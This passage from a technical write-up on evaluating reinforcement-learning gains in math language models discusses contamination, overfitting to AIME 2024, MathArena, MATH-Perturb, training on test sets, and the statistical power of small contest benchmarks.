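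Agreement between the two starting models was much weaker. On 152 problems that both solved sometimes but in no more than half of attempts, the average gains correlated at only 0.25 (interval 0.09 to 0.42), or about 0.31 after allowing for noise in both averages. Which problems improve depends mainly on the starting model, and a language model's labels for topic, number of steps and similar features explained almost none of the pattern. For a team with one new run, the best predictor of gains on each problem was an existing model trained from the same starting point. Its gains correlated with the new run's at 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measurement on the starting model itself.

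STILL-3 and Open-RS3 had the two smallest MATH-500 gains for the distilled model, and neither gain was significant. Even so, both models seem to have changed in the same direction as the more successful ones. After correction for noise, the gains of STILL-3 correlated at about 0.58 with the average of the other seven runs, and those of Open-RS3 at about 0.40. These correlations come from Duan's problems, which are hard ones from several competitions, rather than from MATH-500. The shared estimate of the starting rate also inflates these two figures most, because a fixed error matters more when the gains are small.

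Agreement between runs also doesn't show why the problems improved. One of the ten Qwen runs came from the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, so at least some of the shared pattern may arise without an informative reward. Changes in answer formatting also easily make runs agree. Duan's main analysis for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B leaves out problems on which the starting model often failed to box an answer. With those problems included, the shared effect rose from 36% of a single run's variance to 87%.

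## Confirm the gain on new problems and other models

A gain on MATH-500 can be statistically solid and depend on correct rewards, and still not carry over to anything else. The model may have improved only on problems it has partly memorised, or only on problems written like those in MATH. The method may also work only on one unusual starting model. Four further tests check these possibilities, and each covers only some of them:

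| Further test | What a repeated gain rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contests held after all the training data was collected | recall of these problems and their answers | luck, because contests are small |
| MATH problems with changed numbers or conditions | recall of the original answers | recall of the solution method |
| Older problems from other sources | a gain tied to MATH's style | contamination, because these problems are public too |
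| Starting models from another family | a quirk of one family's pre-training | contamination in both families |

Failure to repeat the gain on a new test is harder to interpret than success, because the test may be too small to detect the gain or so hard that neither model solves much of it.

### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The Qwen2.5 models came out between the 2024 and 2025 contests, so they could have trained on the first but not on the second. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both contests in their standardised evaluation, averaging ten runs per model:

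| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| SimpleRLZoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 22.7% | 8.7% → 10.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
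| OpenThinker (fine-tuned on solutions) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on the newer contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this a troubling sign of overfitting, and conclude that reinforcement learning is more prone to it than fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning can overfit a model to AIME 2024 without using its problems. Oat-Zero's developers may have adjusted their settings until the AIME 2024 score rose, or the training may have brought out answers the starting model had already memorised. The second explanation is plausible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which recalled some of the 2024 problems in the partial-prompt test.

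Greater difficulty could also shrink the gain. The untrained model scores 20.7% on AIME 2024 but only 8.7% on AIME 2025, and a harder test usually leaves less room for improvement in points. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Oat-Zero's training multiplied the odds by 1.49 on AIME 2024. The same factor would raise the AIME 2025 score from 8.7% to 12.4%, an expected gain of 3.7 points instead of 7.3.

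The remaining shortfall of 3.6 points is about one problem in 30. Based on the published spread between runs, sampling noise gives each gain a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too small to explain the whole difference between 7.3 and 0.1. But the choice of problems also matters. If the gain on AIME 2024 came from four or five problems whose success rates rose by 50 percentage points, another contest could easily have included fewer such problems. Allowing for this variation in both years, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of roughly 5 points.

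Overfitting probably explains part of the contrast for Oat-Zero and LIMR, but two contests of this size are too little evidence to tell how much. Reinforcement learning clearly doesn't always cause overfitting, since DeepScaleR gained about 8 points in both years. Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain also held up. Its starting score of exactly zero suggests formatting trouble, but the trained model beat the official instruction-tuned model by 8.4 points on AIME 2025.

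### How MathArena gathers fresh problems

Human results offer a better correction for difficulty. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used them to compare models across years. MathArena is a public leaderboard that tests models on competitions soon after they take place:

1. Choose a competition that is hard enough for current models and whose organisers check their problems for originality.
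2. Copy out the problems and check each one by hand for errors.
3. Within hours or days, draw four answers per problem from each model, using the settings its developer recommends.
4. Grade the final answers with a program and with a language model, and have a person look at any disagreement.
5. Mark on the leaderboard any model that came out after the competition.

The team compared two years by matching scores according to their rank among human contestants. If the top 5% of people scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model with 50% in 2025 should score about 60% in 2024. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40% higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student contest run by Harvard and MIT. The method is imperfect because different problems are hard for people and for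 models. But that difference could explain the larger excess on the AIME only if it were specific to that contest, and contamination is the simpler explanation.

A new contest can still contain old problems. With the help of an AI search tool, Balunovic and colleagues found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, and 1 of the 30 from HMMT 2025. The first AIME 2025 problem asks for the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and a question on Quora had already asked when $b+7$ divides $9b+7$. (Since $9(b+7)-(9b+7)=56$, $b+7$ must divide 56, which leaves bases 21 and 49.)

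The team says that the eight problems are mostly easier ones and don't affect its overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, which would solve them anyway, but less reassuring for small ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 2.6 of the 30 problems on average, and all of those could be among the eight. A team that uses AIME 2025 on a small model should therefore report the gain with and without the eight problems.

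MathArena's error bars are also too narrow for claims about new contests. For a model that scores 50% on 30 problems, the published margin is ±8.9 points, calculated as if all 120 answers were independent. If half the variance of a single answer comes from the choice of problems, the margin should be about ±14 points. Pooling contests reduces this uncertainty, and it is reasonable here because models rank similarly on AIME, HMMT and Carnegie Mellon's contest, with correlations above 0.8.

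### Altered versions of MATH problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two new versions of each of 279 level 5 problems, 164 from the MATH training set and 115 from the test set. The simple version needs the same method as the original, while the hard version needs a different and more difficult one.

Twelve PhD students wrote the new versions, making as few edits as possible while always changing the answer. A second person checked each one, and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the listed one. In one original problem, three of the ten people sitting around a table give a presentation, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups do, so the answer is $\frac{1}{12}$. In the hard version, the three present in order, and each presenter after the first must sit next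 to the previous one. The second presenter can sit in any of ten seats, and the other two can be arranged on either side in two ways, so the answer is $\frac{20}{720} = \frac{1}{36}$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts, and about a third of its mistakes came from solving the original problem instead.

These are the results for five of the 18 models tested:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
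|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-RL, 7B | 37.3% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The large drops on the hard versions are weak evidence of memorisation, because those problems are harder by design. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on them and attributed 40% to memorised methods, but with so few cases the true share could be between about 22% and 61%.

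Drops on the simple versions are more informative. MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems taken from the training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set, so it had evidently memorised training problems. Most other models lost only a few points, mainly on problems from the training set. With one answer to each of 279 problems, a drop has a standard error of about 3 points, so Qwen's 7-point drop is probably real and DeepSeekMath's 4-point drop may not be.

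The experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning makes models more dependent on the original problems, because it includes no model both before and after such training. The comparison between models doesn't point that way. DeepSeekMath-RL, trained with GRPO, lost 4.0 points on the simple versions, and NuminaMath-7B-CoT, which was fine-tuned on written solutions, lost 3.6. A proper test needs four scores, for the starting model ($S$) and the trained model ($T$) on the original and altered problems:

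$$(T_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{original}}) - (T_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{altered}})$$

If training raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on the original problems and from 55% to 58% on the simple versions, 7 of the 10 points gained on the originals don't carry over. The trained model scores 12 points lower on the simple versions than on the originals, but 5 points of that gap were there before training.

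Changing the numbers in a problem can also change its difficulty. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a benchmark that varies numbers at six levels to test how models handle different magnitudes. Anyone altering MATH-500 should keep the new numbers about as large as the old ones. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy caused by harder arithmetic may be mistaken for evidence that the model had memorized the original problems.

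### Training on the test set itself

The usual defence of a MATH-500 gain is that the model never trained on those 500 problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much that matters by training on the test problems deliberately. (This Chen is not the one who introduced the pass@k estimator or the one who studied clipping.) They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, once with MATH's training problems and once with its test problems, and scored both on the test. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG), is

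$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the test accuracy of the model that trained on the test problems, and $P_{\text{train}}$ is that of the model that trained on the training problems.

| Problems used for GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| a tenth of the training set | 63.9% | 73.6% |
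| the whole training set | 64.6% | 74.0% |
| the test set | 64.6% | 74.0% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model the OPG is −0.05%, so training on the test problems gave no advantage. Llama-3-8B's two scores were also nearly equal, at 43.75% and 43.82%. Some other settings left a small gap. With a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference copy, the 7B model trained on the test problems led by 1.2 points, about a fifth of the total gain.

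Chen and colleagues conclude that a held-out test from the same source no longer measures generalisation. Their result is also consistent with a more favourable reading, that GRPO taught general habits, such as finishing the answer or checking a step, which help equally on all MATH problems. A small gap between seen and unseen problems normally means that a model hasn't overfitted, and a tenth of the training set was enough for most of the 7B model's gain. But the training and test problems are so similar that the test score can't show whether those habits help on anything unlike MATH.

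The result is mildly reassuring about contamination, since a few test problems leaking into the reinforcement-learning data would have added little here. But training lasted only five passes over the data. Yue and colleagues trained a model for far longer on a small olympiad set, and it did much better on those problems than on unseen ones, so we can't assume a near-zero gap for long runs on small sets of hard problems. Chen and colleagues also argue that the gains over the starting model rule out earlier leakage into pre-training. This doesn't follow, because a model that has already seen both sets can still improve on both.

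Their comparison with fine-tuning is less useful, because fine-tuning damaged the model. The 7B model scored 68.8% before fine-tuning, 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test set, and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training problems. Training on the test set mostly made up for the damage but didn't raise the score above where it started.

### Problems from other sources

Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 problems with similar embeddings and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, sorted by distance from the training problems. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the nearest set, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3 on the next three, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.3 points on the nearest set to a loss of 3.8 on the farthest. Each figure probably has a standard error of 3 points or more, so neither loss is convincing by itself. The steady decline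 in both models is better evidence that gains shrink with distance, at least after such narrow training.

A gain can carry over to some existing benchmarks and not others. In the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500, 17 on Minerva and 15 on OlympiadBench. Its improvement therefore wasn't confined to MATH's own problems, despite its poor result on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR gained 8 points on AIME 2025 but only half a point on Minerva, which has many physics problems. Minerva and OlympiadBench predate these models, so gains on them are evidence of breadth but don't rule out contamination.

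Chen and colleagues also tried a more extreme change, rewriting MATH problems around false rules. One problem required adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing. The trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, often because it applied the normal rule. Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence of recitation, but they don't report the starting model's score on the rewritten problems, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop. The drop may also reflect a reasonable tendency to ignore instructions that look like mistakes.

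### Other starting models, and a 2026 method on AIME 2025

The best reason to test a method on several model families is that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama or OLMo. Two Qwen models don't count as two families, because their developer probably trained both on much of the same data. OLMo's training data is public, so a team can search it for the test problems.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests OM-GRPO, a method that trains without an answer key, on two Qwen models and one Llama model. OM-GRPO rewards each answer according to how many others in the group agree with it, but excludes the tokens inside the answer box from the update. This prevents the model from raising its reward simply by making one popular answer more likely, which is how training on majority votes tends to collapse. Ye and colleagues conclude that OM-GRPO beats other methods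 without an answer key and matches training with one.

| Starting model and test | Before | With answer key | OM-GRPO | Best rival without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.2% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 46.9% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 44.4% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
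| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On MATH-500, both parts of the conclusion hold up fairly well. On AIME 2025, only the improvement over the starting model holds up, and it is clear only for Qwen2.5-7B. OM-GRPO scores 2.7 points below training with the answer key on both Qwen models, slightly more than the published sampling margins would explain. On every model, at least one rival method scores higher than OM-GRPO. Those leads are small enough to be noise, but AIME 2025 still doesn't confirm OM-GRPO's advantage. It is also a fully clean test only for the two older models, since Qwen3 came out after the contest.

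Llama's AIME 2025 scores are too low to show whether the method works, because 0.2% is one correct answer in 480. Testing a small model requires an easier set of new problems. The MATH-500 scores are more useful. Training with the answer key raised Llama's score by 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 26, although the two models started only 5 points apart. Some of that difference may come from the set-up. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with a chat template, which lowers its starting score, while the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned with its template. A fair comparison between model families would use either two base models or two instruction-tuned models, each with a prompt that suits it.

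### Small clean tests and large exposed ones

New contests are clean but too small to detect most gains, while MATH is large enough but exposed. The table gives the smallest gain that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time, with 16 answers per problem and the same assumptions as before about models near 85% accuracy:

| Test | Problems | Smallest detectable gain | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
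| AIME 2025 | 30 | 9.8 points | new to models whose data predates February 2025 |
| Four 2025 contests from MathArena | 130 | 4.7 points | mostly the same, with some later dates |
| Simple versions from MATH-Perturb | 279 | 3.2 points | new answers, old methods |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.4 points | public since 2021 |
| Full MATH test | 5,000 | 0.8 points | public since 2021 |

Pooling recent contests is a better way to get a larger clean test than generating arithmetic problems like those in RandomCalculation. The contests must be later than all the training data, including the data used to train any model that wrote solutions for the training set. For a model trained on data from late 2025, AIME 2025 is as open to contamination as AIME 2024 was for Qwen2.5, so the newer model's developers would need contests from 2026.

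A gain that is significant on MATH-500 but not on AIME may still be present on AIME. Suppose a model gains 3 ± 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 1 ± 7 points on AIME 2025. The AIME result is compatible with a true gain of 3 points, no gain, or a loss of 5 points. To claim that the gain failed to carry over, a team has to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two gains, and with one contest of 30 problems that interval will nearly always include zero.
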